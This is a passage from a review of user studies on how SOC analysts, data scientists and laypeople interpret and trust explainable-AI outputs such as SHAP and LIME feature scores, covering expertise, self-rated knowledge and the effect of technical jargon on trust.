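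A SOC could have the same problem if its logging software recorded missing login times as midnight. If times were missing more often in the records of past attacks, the model would learn to associate midnight with attacks, and "login at 00:00" could top the list of reasons. An analyst might accept this because attackers often work at night. A data scientist who checked the logs would also find a link between midnight and attacks.

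Some participants trusted the tools because other people use them. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that the popular tool showed them "for a reason". Two participants used the tools less than they could have. One became sceptical after realising that they did not understand how SHAP calculated its values, wanted to recheck every earlier answer, and ended up doubting that the tool was very useful. Most of the other participants seem not to have noticed similar gaps in their own understanding.

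To test how far this acceptance would go, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for about half of the 197 survey participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct names, but they were about as confident in the explanations. They were no more likely to express suspicion and rated the model about equally ready to deploy. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness for deployment above neutral. One person who saw rearranged names built a story from education, full-time work, marriage and race, and said that it "makes actual sense".

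Everyone in these two studies had some experience with machine learning. The results therefore show that trained people can misread feature scores badly, but not whether they do so more or less often than untrained people.

### Trusting the same numbers for different reasons

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) described a case study with hints that people familiar with the technical side of computing differed from others in how understandable they found an explanation and how much confidence it gave them. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), first released in July 2021 as *The Who in Explainable AI*, compared two such groups directly.

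Participants imagined they were stuck under a protective dome on another planet while three robots tried to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of each robot succeeding and failing. The robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves, and differed only in their commentary. The reasons robot explained in everyday language why it was making each move. The announcement robot just stated the move, for example "I will move right". The numbers robot displayed a set of numbers without labels.

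The numbers were *Q-values*, which estimate how much future reward each possible move will bring. In a situation $s$, the robot's software picks the move $a$ with the highest value:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

If moving right has a Q-value of 2.1 and moving up has 1.4, the robot moves right. The numbers show which move the software rates higher and by how much, but not why. Participants couldn't easily work out even the ranking, because nobody told them what the numbers were or which number belonged to which move.

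One group was 96 undergraduates in an AI course at a US university who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the technique behind the robots. The other was 83 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups were adults aged 25 or younger with similar levels of education. They ranked the robots from first to third on five qualities, with no ties, and explained each ranking in writing.

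The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the reasons robot, which did best overall. They disagreed more about the other two:

| Quality | Preferred by AI students | Preferred by people without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | No clear preference | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear preference |
| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
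| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Willingness to give it another chance | No clear preference | Announcements |

Across all five qualities, the students' odds of giving the numbers robot a higher rank were about 2.2 times those of the other group. The gap was widest for understandability, where the ratio was almost 9. Some of that difference may reflect real understanding, since a small minority of students worked out that the robot made the move with the highest number, and a few guessed that the numbers had to do with rewards.

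Most of the students' reasons had less to do with understanding. They found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, yet they ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent. They took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work, although the robot that made announcements ran the same algorithm. Many also expected that once they had worked out what the numbers meant, they could use them to fix the robot or predict its behaviour. One student wanted to "fix things" as an engineer and saw numbers as something to manipulate. But even a student who decoded every Q-value would not have learned why the software had come to rate one move above another.

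Some people without AI knowledge thought the numbers seemed intelligent because they could not understand them. Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. But on most qualities, this group preferred the robot that announced its actions, partly because they could check that it did what it had just said. Ehsan and colleagues had designed the announcements as a neutral baseline with no explanatory value and had not expected anyone to use them this way.

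Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the AI students were more inclined to over-trust numbers. Their evidence is weaker than the table might suggest. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numbers robot on intelligence (p = 0.18), but the students ranked the announcement robot significantly lower than the other group did (p = 0.03). Participants had to rank the three robots without ties, so moving one down moved another up. The students' rankings may therefore reflect a low opinion of the plain announcements as much as a high opinion of the numbers.

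The experiment also measured impressions. Nobody had to accept or reject a robot's move, so the rankings don't show over-reliance. The two groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of AI, and Ehsan and colleagues name familiarity with technology as one possibility. When the first version came out, VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) presented the result as a finding about experts, but the people with an AI background in the published study were undergraduates, typically in their third year.

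Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the same mental shortcuts might help explain why data scientists over-trust SHAP. The participants who trusted SHAP without fully understanding it fit that idea. But a SHAP chart names its features, so it gives readers more information than a row of bare numbers does.

### Experience among ordinary users

In two later studies, each with a mixed group of 149 online participants, machine-learning knowledge mostly did not predict who did better. This suggests that such knowledge does not cleanly separate good readers from bad ones.

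*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) used a task that resembles the Tier 1 work of sorting alerts. Participants had 20 minutes to check up to 100 online comments that a model had classified as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten most important words, and a bar chart showed their weights. Participants could overrule the model and correct the weights. Afterwards they answered 12 questions about how the system worked, worth up to 15 points in total.

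Participants' ratings of their own AI experience did not predict how well they understood the system, how well they thought they understood it, how much they trusted it, or how actively they looked for its mistakes. Age and the personality trait of openness weakly predicted actual understanding. Participants 30 years older scored about 2 points lower on average, and people who were more open to new ideas also scored slightly lower. Together, age and five personality traits accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

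But the range of experience was narrow. No participant rated their experience above 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 95% rated it between 1 and 4. The study therefore compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners, and Nimmo and colleagues describe it as a study of lay users. It provides little evidence about how differently a SOC analyst and the data scientist who built the detector would read the same explanation.

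Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, again used the census task and SHAP, and added a ten-question test of machine-learning knowledge to the self-ratings. Only people who got at least half of the questions right could continue. Their jobs ranged from IT professional and project manager to nurse practitioner. They first judged the incomes of eight people without help, and later judged the same eight with the model's prediction and a SHAP chart. The researchers had picked borderline cases, four that the model got right and four that it got wrong.

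Khadar and colleagues counted both over-reliance and under-reliance. They counted a wrong answer as over-reliance only if the participant had first been right and then switched to match the model. Participants over-relied or under-relied in 22% of cases, or nearly two of the eight. In the main analysis, neither experience nor test scores predicted how often they did so. When the researchers included demographics, participants with higher test scores were slightly more confident in the AI, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 6 for each extra correct answer.

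In an exploratory analysis that allowed for curved relationships, people with higher test scores relied on the AI inappropriately less often. This is weak evidence that training would help. The fitted curve was practically a straight line, so allowing for curves doesn't explain why the simpler model had missed the effect. Khadar and colleagues also don't list the effect among the significant results of their model that combined all the characteristics. They ran many tests, and a few would probably come out significant by chance. Earlier research is also mixed. They cite four studies in which AI experience went with better reliance and four that suggest otherwise.

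The lack of a strong effect here doesn't contradict Ehsan and colleagues, who chose groups that were as different as possible. By contrast, Nimmo and colleagues had almost no experienced participants, and Khadar and colleagues excluded the least knowledgeable. Large differences in training might matter even if small ones don't. But in a SOC whose analysts all know a little machine learning, there is not much reason to expect those who know slightly more to read the lists better.

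### What training seems to change

These studies compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so they can't tell us how a course would affect a particular analyst. The results show, however, that a background in machine learning is not enough to prevent misreadings.

It is less certain whether training replaces one kind of misreading with another. The best evidence comes from what students wrote in the robot study. Some untrained people trusted the numbers because the numbers seemed too advanced to understand, while students trusted them because they expected to decode them. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, but the students also expected to be able to act on them. Testing this would require giving trained and untrained people the same explanation and recording which false conclusions each group draws from it. Kaur and colleagues had no untrained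 group, and Ehsan and colleagues asked for impressions of the robots instead of testing specific conclusions.

The results apply most directly when a SOC asks a data scientist to approve a vendor's dashboard. The data scientist will probably read the ranking correctly, but may still misunderstand the scale or invent a reason for a strange result. A second data scientist with the same habits might accept that reason.

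### Self-rated expertise

The data from Khadar and colleagues suggest that asking staff how much they know about machine learning is a poor way to decide who should get more explanation. Participants' ratings of their own experience correlated strongly with the hours they said they had spent on machine learning (0.83) but only weakly with their scores on a knowledge test (0.29). The different self-reports agreed with one another much better than any of them agreed with the test. The true correlation between self-ratings and knowledge may be somewhat stronger, because the study excluded people with low scores and a ten-question test is noisy.

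People's sense of whether they have understood an explanation can also be a poor guide to whether they have. In the comment-checking study, the correlation between perceived and actual understanding was 0.01. Kaur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, but their questions were about what the charts showed. As Xuan and colleagues found with their bar chart, confidence can be a fair guide to whether someone can read a chart but a poor guide to whether they know what it leaves out.

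Self-reports can still separate people who have never trained a model from people who do it every day, but they are too crude to identify analysts whose readings don't need checking. A test of general machine learning knowledge is more objective, but the one Khadar and colleagues used covered topics such as types of data, overfitting and bias. An analyst could do well on it and still misread a list of feature scores.

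## Does security experience protect against misreading?

In an experiment with 139 people who knew about cybersecurity, explanations lowered trust in an AI system but did not improve the decisions people made with it. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) studied the blocking of malicious domains. Companies block domains to keep staff and infected machines away from sites that attackers use to steal passwords or control malware. Blocking the wrong domain can cut staff off from a supplier, while missing a malicious one leaves the attacker's site accessible.

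In Roch and colleagues' experiment, each participant judged the system either with or without explanations. Those who had explanations reported lower trust in the system. They did not find the task more demanding, but they did no better at it. All the participants knew about security, though they did not necessarily work in a SOC, so the experiment can't show whether people without that knowledge would also have trusted the system less. It could also have missed a modest benefit from explanations. Even if the 139 participants had been split into just two equal groups, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and smaller differences can matter over thousands of decisions.

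### Healthy checking or rejected advice

A person can lose trust in a system by reading its explanation correctly or by misreading it, so lower trust alone does not show that security knowledge protects people from being misled.

Participants' comments suggested that they applied their own criteria. Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021) describe how experts judge a web address by looking for discrepancies between the data and what they expected. An expert might check who registered the domain, or how long the site has existed and how popular it is. Someone who checks a blocked address this way and finds that the domain belongs to a supplier the company has used for years has good grounds for overruling the system.

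The same habit can lead an expert to wrongly reject the system's decision. An expert who always checks the registration date first may decide that the system missed something basic if the feature list doesn't mention the date. But the date may have ranked just below the features shown, or the hosting provider feature may have captured the same information. Roch and colleagues also suggest that showing the system's decision boundaries, the points at which it switches from one decision to the other, may create ambiguity and mistrust. If the system blocks at 0.50 and an analyst sees that a hyphen in the domain name raised the score from 0.49 to 0.52, the block may look arbitrary even when the domain is malicious.

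Some invented numbers show why overall performance can't settle which of these happened. Suppose the system is right about 80 of 100 domains, and people without explanations accept all its decisions. People with explanations reject ten:

| Decisions that people reject | Correct final decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 wrong ones | 90 |
| 5 wrong and 5 right ones | 80 |
| 2 wrong and 8 right ones (rejecting at random) | 74 |

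In the middle row, people reject 25% of the system's wrong decisions and only about 6% of its right ones. They can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but performance stays at 80 because the system is right much more often than it is wrong, so the right decisions they reject cancel out the wrong ones they catch. Performance would also stay at 80 if people trusted the system less but still accepted all its decisions. The paper's title suggests that something like this happened. Telling the two cases apart would require counting how often people accepted the system's right decisions and how often they accepted its wrong ones.

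Trust may not settle at one level. Singh and Mulgund's *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* describes professionals who move back and forth between deference and scepticism, and who override the system with later scrutiny in mind. An analyst may therefore reject a decision because it would be hard to defend to a manager, even if they don't think it is wrong. Singh and Mulgund also found that attention shifted from the signal to the explanation, which is a risk if the explanation is easier to read than the logs. According to *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, scepticism can also become *persistent resistance*, in which analysts distrust a tool because of early failures and continue to distrust it after it has improved.

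### How good are analysts' own criteria?

Checking a system against one's own criteria is only as reliable as those criteria. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a field study of how well analysts can state their reasons. The participants were 12 full-time analysts, from junior to senior, at a single SOC in the region of Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

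Moosmann's team took six cases from the SOC's own alerts, all several weeks old so that nobody would remember them. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real problem or a false alarm and to write down why. They used their usual monitoring software and the asset database, which lists the company's machines and what each one is for. The SOC had no AI tools and the exercise did not allow any, so the results concern how analysts reason about alerts, not how they read feature scores.

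| Case | Type, as the study classified it | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, allowed by a special firewall rule | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Attempt to contact an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
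| Malicious script, quarantined by security software | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. They gave reasons for 57 of those 60 decisions, and 22 of the reasons named the actual cause, which is the 39% that Moosmann and colleagues report. Measured against all 72 decisions, they got both the decision and the reason right 31% of the time. (The counts for the individual cases add up to 23 correct reasons, so the paper's own figures disagree by one.)

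The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six cases were false alarms and an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. The analysts did recognise the two real problems in 19 of 24 attempts. But on the four false alarms, a general sense that most alerts are harmless would have helped them without giving them anything specific to write down.

The developers' traffic is the clearest example. Eleven analysts called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. The reason was how the company had set up its network, which an analyst couldn't work out from the alert alone. Some participants confirmed that they had decided because the traffic felt normal. Analysts did much better on the vulnerability scan because they could cite the asset database, which identified the machine as a scanner.

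On the real problems, several people simply repeated the tools' output. One gave the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet", as the reason for believing it. Others wrote that the security software had recognised the file as malicious, but that could be said of any file it flags, including those it flags by mistake. An analyst who confirms a login alert "because of the new country" may likewise be repeating the feature list. The model already used the new country in its decision, so mentioning it again adds no evidence.

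### Experience and confidence

Neither experience nor confidence was a reliable sign of good reasoning in this group. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while another who rated their own SOC ability as low gave several correct ones. A third was very confident, finished in 18 minutes and did not look at details such as addresses and domains. These are individual cases, and 12 people are too few to estimate how strongly experience and good reasoning are related.

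Moosmann and colleagues attribute the best results to how participants worked. They name three top performers who looked at several log fields, compared the monitoring software with the asset database, and searched for related events. Working this way is sensible, but their scores don't clearly set them apart from the other participants. Two of the three got all six decisions and two reasons right, but so did one of the other participants, and another gave three correct reasons.

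Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for, such as what a machine was for or who owned an address, was already in the logs or the asset database. They had about five minutes per case and struggled to find it. A longer feature list might not help people in that position, since they would have more to search through.

The 39% also depends on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. They accepted a reason if it showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst, and they rejected every reason attached to a wrong decision. Three people marked the answers and initially agreed on 82% of them. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but explained it badly, so the study shows only that these analysts often failed to write down a correct reason.

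### Why staff's own reasons make a poor standard

In a study by Moosmann and colleagues, more than half of the reasons participants gave for correct decisions were wrong or too vague. This is a strong argument against testing whether people read an explanation correctly by asking experienced staff why an alert is real and comparing their reasons with the feature list.

In an invented example, a backup program keeps trying to log in with an expired password and fails 40 times. The model flags the account, and "failed logins" has the highest feature score. An analyst writes "password-guessing attack, many failed logins". The feature list is accurate about the model, and the analyst's reason matches the list, but there was no attack. A test that rewards this match would give both the analyst and the explanation full marks.

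The test would also penalise some people who read the list correctly. Another analyst might recognise the backup account, dismiss the alert and write only "normal for this account". That reason doesn't mention the top feature, but the analyst may still know that failed logins raised the score. Someone has to ask the analyst what the feature scores show about the model to judge the reading, and find out what happened on the network to judge the decision.

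Even researchers can find it hard to tell whether an alarm is real. Moosmann and colleagues classify the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. Nine analysts received credit for dismissing it. If the footnote is right, some of the three who received no credit may have noticed something important.

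There is little other research. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents and found only one peer-reviewed study, by Kersten and colleagues in 2024, that asked SOC practitioners both to sort alerts and to justify their decisions. Its four analysts were right in 36 of 40 decisions, but they chose their justifications from a prepared list. A list makes the answers easier to mark, but it can also suggest a reason to someone who decided by instinct.

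### Showing SHAP and LIME to SOC staff

*Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022) deals more directly with feature scores. Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one organisation's SOC. Most had a master's degree, and on average they rated their experience as high. Each discussed an alert from a hand-written detection rule and a similar alert from a neural network. They saw the neural network's alert without an explanation, with one from LIME, and with one from SHAP.

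The hand-written rule raised an alert when one address sent more than 50 connection requests in a second, a sign that someone may be scanning for open ports. Anyone who can read the rule knows what triggered the alert. For the neural network, participants saw the three features with the highest scores, a summary of the training data and a short text about why the features might matter. The SHAP table scored a protocol value at 0.18, a time-to-live of 254 at 0.14 and a window size of zero at 0.09, and gave the sum of all the scores as 8.2. The network's output runs from 0 to 1, so 8.2 is probably a misprint for 0.82, in which case the three features made up half of the total.

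Participants found the hand-written rule detailed and easy to understand, but rigid. They thought the machine-learning alert gave a better overview but did not explain enough to base a decision on. Overall, they saw no speed advantage in either kind. One participant was more enthusiastic about SHAP and LIME, which highlighted features "I never would have thought of checking" and offered a place to start. Eriksson and Grov count this as a new insight that explanations can provide.

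An unfamiliar feature in an explanation is not always an insight into attacks. The time-to-live counter drops by one at each router, and some systems start it at 255, so a value of 254 can mean that the sender was one router away. In laboratory data, that value may identify the machine the researchers used to launch attacks. A network specialist is well placed to notice this, while someone without that background would probably accept 254 as a technical-looking sign of trouble. But unless the specialist suspects a laboratory quirk, as with the sequence number in the 5G data, the unfamiliar feature may look like a clever discovery by the model about attackers.

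In Eriksson and Grov's study, many analysts wanted more machine-learning detail than SHAP and LIME provided, including an explanation of how the model works in general, although the researchers had expected them to want such details hidden. Participants also thought it relevant how well the rule or model behind an alert had performed in the past. This shows good judgement, because analysts can learn from a model's record how many of its alerts turned out to be real, which they can't learn from a list of feature scores.

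These were opinions about one type of attack, and nobody tested whether the participants understood the scores. Eriksson and Grov cite a 2020 assessment in which Oesch and colleagues found that SOC analysts did not understand how their machine-learning tools generated scores, and that this led to both misuse and mistrust. This is more direct evidence that security staff can make either mistake, although it concerns the tools' scores and not SHAP lists in particular.

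### What each tier asks for

The larger study by Rastogi and colleagues also recorded preferences. They surveyed 248 people and then interviewed 24 SOC professionals with one to seven years of experience. Participants needed at least a year of SOC experience.

| Role | Interviews | What they wanted from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 9 | A short summary, known signs of an attack, and what to do next |
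| Tier 2 | 11 | An account of how alerts on different systems are connected |
| Tier 3 | 4 | Details of the model, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time |

Few of the analysts asked for feature scores when an alert first comes in. One ignored lengthy explanations during triage and wanted "straightforward next steps", and a Tier 2 analyst would not look at detailed feature scores first. People with more than three years of experience found step-by-step guidance less useful, though they thought it could help newcomers. Analysts who skip the feature scores during triage can't misread them then, but they may turn to them later when they investigate an incident or write a report. One participant valued the scores because they made it "easier to communicate risk", which could pass a misreading on to someone who never sees the alert.

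The interviews appear to conflict with Eriksson and Grov's finding that analysts wanted to know more about the model, but the situations differed. Eriksson and Grov asked people to compare ways of explaining an alert, which tends to make people curious about the method, while many of the comments Rastogi and colleagues collected were about urgent work. The same analyst could want a one-line summary while handling an urgent alert and a full account of the model before the company buys it.

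Neither study shows that analysts would correctly interpret the information they asked for. Rastogi and colleagues showed people screenshots of dashboards and, in some interviews, explanations written by a language model, and asked which ones were clear, useful or credible. SOC staff's willingness to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant was also self-reported. One analyst reasoned that additional information that was 60% accurate could still save time in almost 60% of cases, and that people would learn from experience to recognise the rest. But they can learn this only if they find out about the errors, and an analyst who wrongly closes an alert about a real intruder may hear nothing more about it for months.

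Some of the survey answers may not have come from analysts. *Survey Perspective* (Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2025) describes 236 responses to a similar survey, some of them written by generative AI. Three researchers kept only the responses they judged to be human, but the paper doesn't state how many remained. Many respondents had little or no experience with tools such as SHAP and LIME. They still preferred charts of feature scores to long text, whereas one of the later interviewees called the graphical elements merely "OK". People who have never used a feature chart at work may not know whether they would use one.

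### The trust curve

Rastogi and colleagues drew a curve from the interviews in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. The idea is plausible, but the curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers sorted interview statements by the complexity of the explanation described and the level of trust expressed, then plotted the average trust for each level of complexity. They did not test how trust changed when people saw the same alert with more and more detail.

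The paper prints 20 of these ratings, from ten analysts. They average 4.75 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, so trust rises at each level. Rastogi and colleagues left out some data for lack of space, and the missing ratings could contain the decline. The categories are also puzzling. The paper classes a comment praising clear signs of an attack up front as high complexity, although it recommends that kind of brief, practical information for busy staff. Other comments in the paper support the idea that too much detail puts people off, but the printed ratings can't show how much detail is too much.

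Security researchers can also make the meaning of feature scores unclear. In a sample screen for Tier 3 staff, part of their proposed CORTEX design, Rastogi and colleagues attribute 92% confidence to an unusual sender domain and 86% to a match with a known malicious attachment. If these were shares of the same score, they would add up to 178%, which is possible only if something else lowers the score. Even an experienced threat hunter couldn't tell from the screen what the percentages measure.

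### Managers, guards and other staff

None of these studies tested managers, guards or other non-technical security staff as a separate group. Rastogi and colleagues interviewed at least one SOC manager but treated the role as equivalent to Tier 3. They also report that people in senior and reporting roles wanted to trace explanations, for example to know which model produced an explanation and when. Traceability would help managers who have to account for a decision months later, but it wouldn't help them understand what a feature score means.

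Mixed samples make it hard to learn about any one role. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed 55 papers with user studies, and only 14 explicitly stated that all participants were SOC professionals. Others combined SOC analysts with other kinds of staff or recruited a broad range of security specialists.

For managers and guards with no training in machine learning, the closest evidence is the experiment by Xuan and colleagues with members of the public. A guard who responds to camera alerts may know the building and its visitors far better than the developer does, and could recognize that the "intruder" is the night cleaner. But the guard would still not know from this what "+0.40" beside "person near entrance" measures.

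## What does technical language do to trust?

Large experiments with members of the public show that technical terms can make a poor explanation more satisfying to people who don't understand the terms. It is much less certain that the terms also make people trust a system more. The effect on security staff probably depends on which field the terms come from.

### Three sources of jargon

The justification for a flagged login can contain jargon from security, from machine learning and from the data itself. As a rough guide:

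| Source | Examples | Probably clear to | Probably shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | lateral movement, credential stuffing | SOC analysts | Managers, guards, many data scientists |
| Machine learning | log-odds, base value | Data scientists | Most analysts, managers and guards |
| Raw feature names | `geo_nov_30d`, `dev_mdm` | The developers who prepared the data | Almost everyone else |

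A Tier 2 analyst may deal with *lateral movement* (an intruder's spread from one machine to others) and *credential stuffing* (trying passwords stolen from another site) every week, while the data scientist who built the detector might have to look both terms up. The analyst might not know that the *base value* is the average score from which SHAP starts. Neither kind of training helps much with raw feature names, the column labels in the data. An experienced analyst or an outside data scientist would have to ask the developers what `geo_nov_30d` means, or guess.

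Technical terms that look like everyday words can cause more trouble than unfamiliar ones. A manager who doesn't recognize "log-odds" knows to ask what it means, but may read "importance: 0.37" without noticing that "importance" has a technical meaning. Analysts and data scientists can also misunderstand each other if the analysts use "anomaly" to mean a possible intrusion and the data scientists use it to mean an unusual data point.

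### When jargon makes an explanation more satisfying

Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 online participants for *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025). They chose topics that few people know about, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. The plain explanation was circular: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version kept the plain wording and added "electromagnetic waves" and colliding "charged leptons". A third replaced the plain words with those terms, which kept it as short as the first.

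Two further experiments used better explanations, which gave either part of the mechanism or every step of it. Participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with the plain version, jargon changed the average ratings as follows:

| Plain explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon as replacement | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon as replacement |
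|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. When jargon replaced the plain words, people found the explanation harder to understand but were more satisfied with it. Circular explanations with added jargon still scored roughly a point lower for satisfaction than complete ones in plain words, although different people rated the two kinds.

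Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice that a circular explanation is missing something and assume that the jargon supplies it. To test this, they asked participants to what extent each explanation had gaps. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps. This reduction in perceived gaps statistically accounted for slightly more than half of jargon's effect on satisfaction in the first test, and for most or all of it in two later tests.

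Those later tests used made-up words. In an explanation of how food waste produces greenhouse gases, for example, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Nobody could have learned anything from these words, yet people still found the circular explanations more satisfying with them than without them.

Jargon may also make some explanations more satisfying because readers take it as a sign that the writer is an expert, but this can't be the whole reason. Participants did credit the source with more expertise when they saw jargon. However, they did this for complete explanations too, and jargon didn't make those more satisfying.

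Two tasks reduced the effect of jargon on satisfaction but did not eliminate it. The effect fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55 after participants tried to answer a follow-up question that the circular text didn't help with, and from about 1.1 to 0.5 after they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. Only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any. The people who dropped the jargon had predicted poorly, before writing, how well others would rate their explanations. An analyst might likewise find a technical justification satisfying and realize only when briefing a manager that it gives them little to pass on.

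Security alerts can be circular too. "Flagged because of anomalous authentication behaviour" may only mean that the login looked unusual, but it sounds like a finding. A readable list of feature scores is more specific, so it is closer to the partial explanations. Jargon either left satisfaction with those unchanged or lowered it. If the comparison holds, technical language is most likely to make the one-line summary at the top of an alert seem better than it is, while writing `geo_nov_30d` instead of "new country" would mainly make the list harder to follow.

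Cruz and Lombrozo suspect that their results depend on people assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, and that a better informed or more sceptical group might react differently. SOC analysts are such a group for security terms, but they may be closer to laypeople for machine learning terms.

### From satisfaction to trust

Jargon would make an analyst accept a wrong alert only if it made the explanation more satisfying, that satisfaction made the analyst trust the system's decision more, and that trust changed what the analyst did. Cruz and Lombrozo tested the first step. They asked participants about the explanation and its source, not about trust in a system, so the link from satisfaction to trust is an inference. They also didn't have participants act on what they read.

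The inference is plausible, given that the AI students in the robot study put some faith in numbers they couldn't interpret. But in several of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. A Tier 1 analyst who reacted this way might be satisfied with a technical justification and still escalate the alert.

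### Plain words about a security technology

Plain wording, by contrast, may help people understand a technology without making them more willing to rely on it. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware that keep other software from reading or changing the data inside. The 966 participants were crowd workers in the United States, and only about 7% had come across the technology before. They imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart-home device that would collect their data and protect it with the technology.

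In the first of two surveys, 469 people each read one of 12 short explanations and judged ten statements as true or false. Some explanations used technical terms such as "confidentiality" and "integrity", while others put the same ideas in everyday words. Half of the explanations also named malicious software elsewhere on the computer as a threat that the technology protects against.

McCall and colleagues conclude that plain explanations that named a specific threat improved understanding most. But the gains were narrow. Naming the threat multiplied the odds of a correct answer to the question about malicious software by 2.7 to 3.7 in three of the four scenarios, but had no clear effect on any of the other nine questions. Everyday wording clearly helped with only one question, about who can access the data, and only in one scenario. People mostly learned just what the added words told them.

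Participants also understood the technology's limits less well than its features, answering 71.5% of questions about limits correctly, compared with 86.5% of those about features. In the second survey, some people also received a list of frequently asked questions. This improved answers about some of the features but made a few answers about the limits worse. On two of the questions about limits, each in one scenario, the odds of a correct answer fell by roughly two-thirds and three-quarters.

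This fits what Xuan and colleagues found with charts, where people read too much into the explanations they understood best. Translating a feature list into plain words would probably help analysts understand what the list contains. It wouldn't show them what they can't conclude from the scores unless someone added a sentence about that too.

In the first survey, no version of the explanation significantly changed participants' willingness to join the study or buy the device. In every scenario, between 20% and 22% said they definitely would. In the second survey, however, information did affect how people felt about the technology. Among those who received some, 80% said its use made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52% of those who received none.

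The questions participants sent in suggest why this wasn't enough. Many asked about hackers, what data the researchers would collect, or who would have access to it. One participant distrusted the technology partly because its name contained the word "trusted". Similarly, an analyst may understand every item on a feature list and still distrust the alert because most of last month's alerts were false.

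Other researchers have found larger effects. Musale and colleagues surveyed 1,049 American adults and found that the same kind of hardware protection made people more comfortable with data collection. McCall and colleagues think the results differ partly because they asked about general willingness and safety, while the earlier survey asked about specific conditions for sharing data. *The Importance of Being Earnest*, an experiment with 1,457 participants, found that trust and willingness to share data increased when a data marketplace claimed to use a privacy technology, whether that technology was real or fictional. The researchers attribute this to the general description of the protection rather than the technology's name, and point out that laypeople cannot verify such claims.

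All these participants were deciding whether to share their own data. Analysts judge one alert after another and can check the logs, so the figures don't apply to them. The result for the fictional technology is still a reason for vendors not to treat higher trust as proof that an explanation is good.

### Simple text, technical text and word clouds

People may also prefer one wording for trust and another for understanding. In *Evaluating Explainable AI (XAI) in Terms of User Gender and Educational Background*, Reeder, Jensen and Ball (2023) had 60 people look at 25 cookie recipes that software had supposedly recommended to a man called Steve. Half the participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

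Each recommendation came with three explanations. The simple text connected the recipe to Steve's tastes in a sentence or two. The technical text also hinted at how the software compared users and analysed reviews. The third explanation was a word cloud made from the most common words in the reviews. After each recipe, participants picked the explanation that increased their trust most and the one they found most useful for understanding the recommendation. These are the shares of all answers in the published tables:

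| Choice | Most trust | Most useful for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text | 46% | 35% |
| Technical text | 34% | 44% |
| Word cloud | 3% | 8% |
| None | 17% | 13% |

The technical text may have come first for understanding because it contained more information, rather than because of its vocabulary. People had all three explanations available at once, so their choices can't show how much they would have trusted a system that offered only one. Nobody checked whether those who found a text useful had understood it correctly.

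The published counts are doubtful because they add up to 1,654 answers, while sixty people answering 25 times should produce 1,500. Reeder and colleagues report that men with a STEM background found the technical text useful for understanding more often than other men did, and that women showed the reverse pattern. But the two groups of women have unequal totals, and the reversal disappears when the counts are converted to percentages. Women with a STEM background favoured the technical text in 49% of their answers, compared with 46% for other women.

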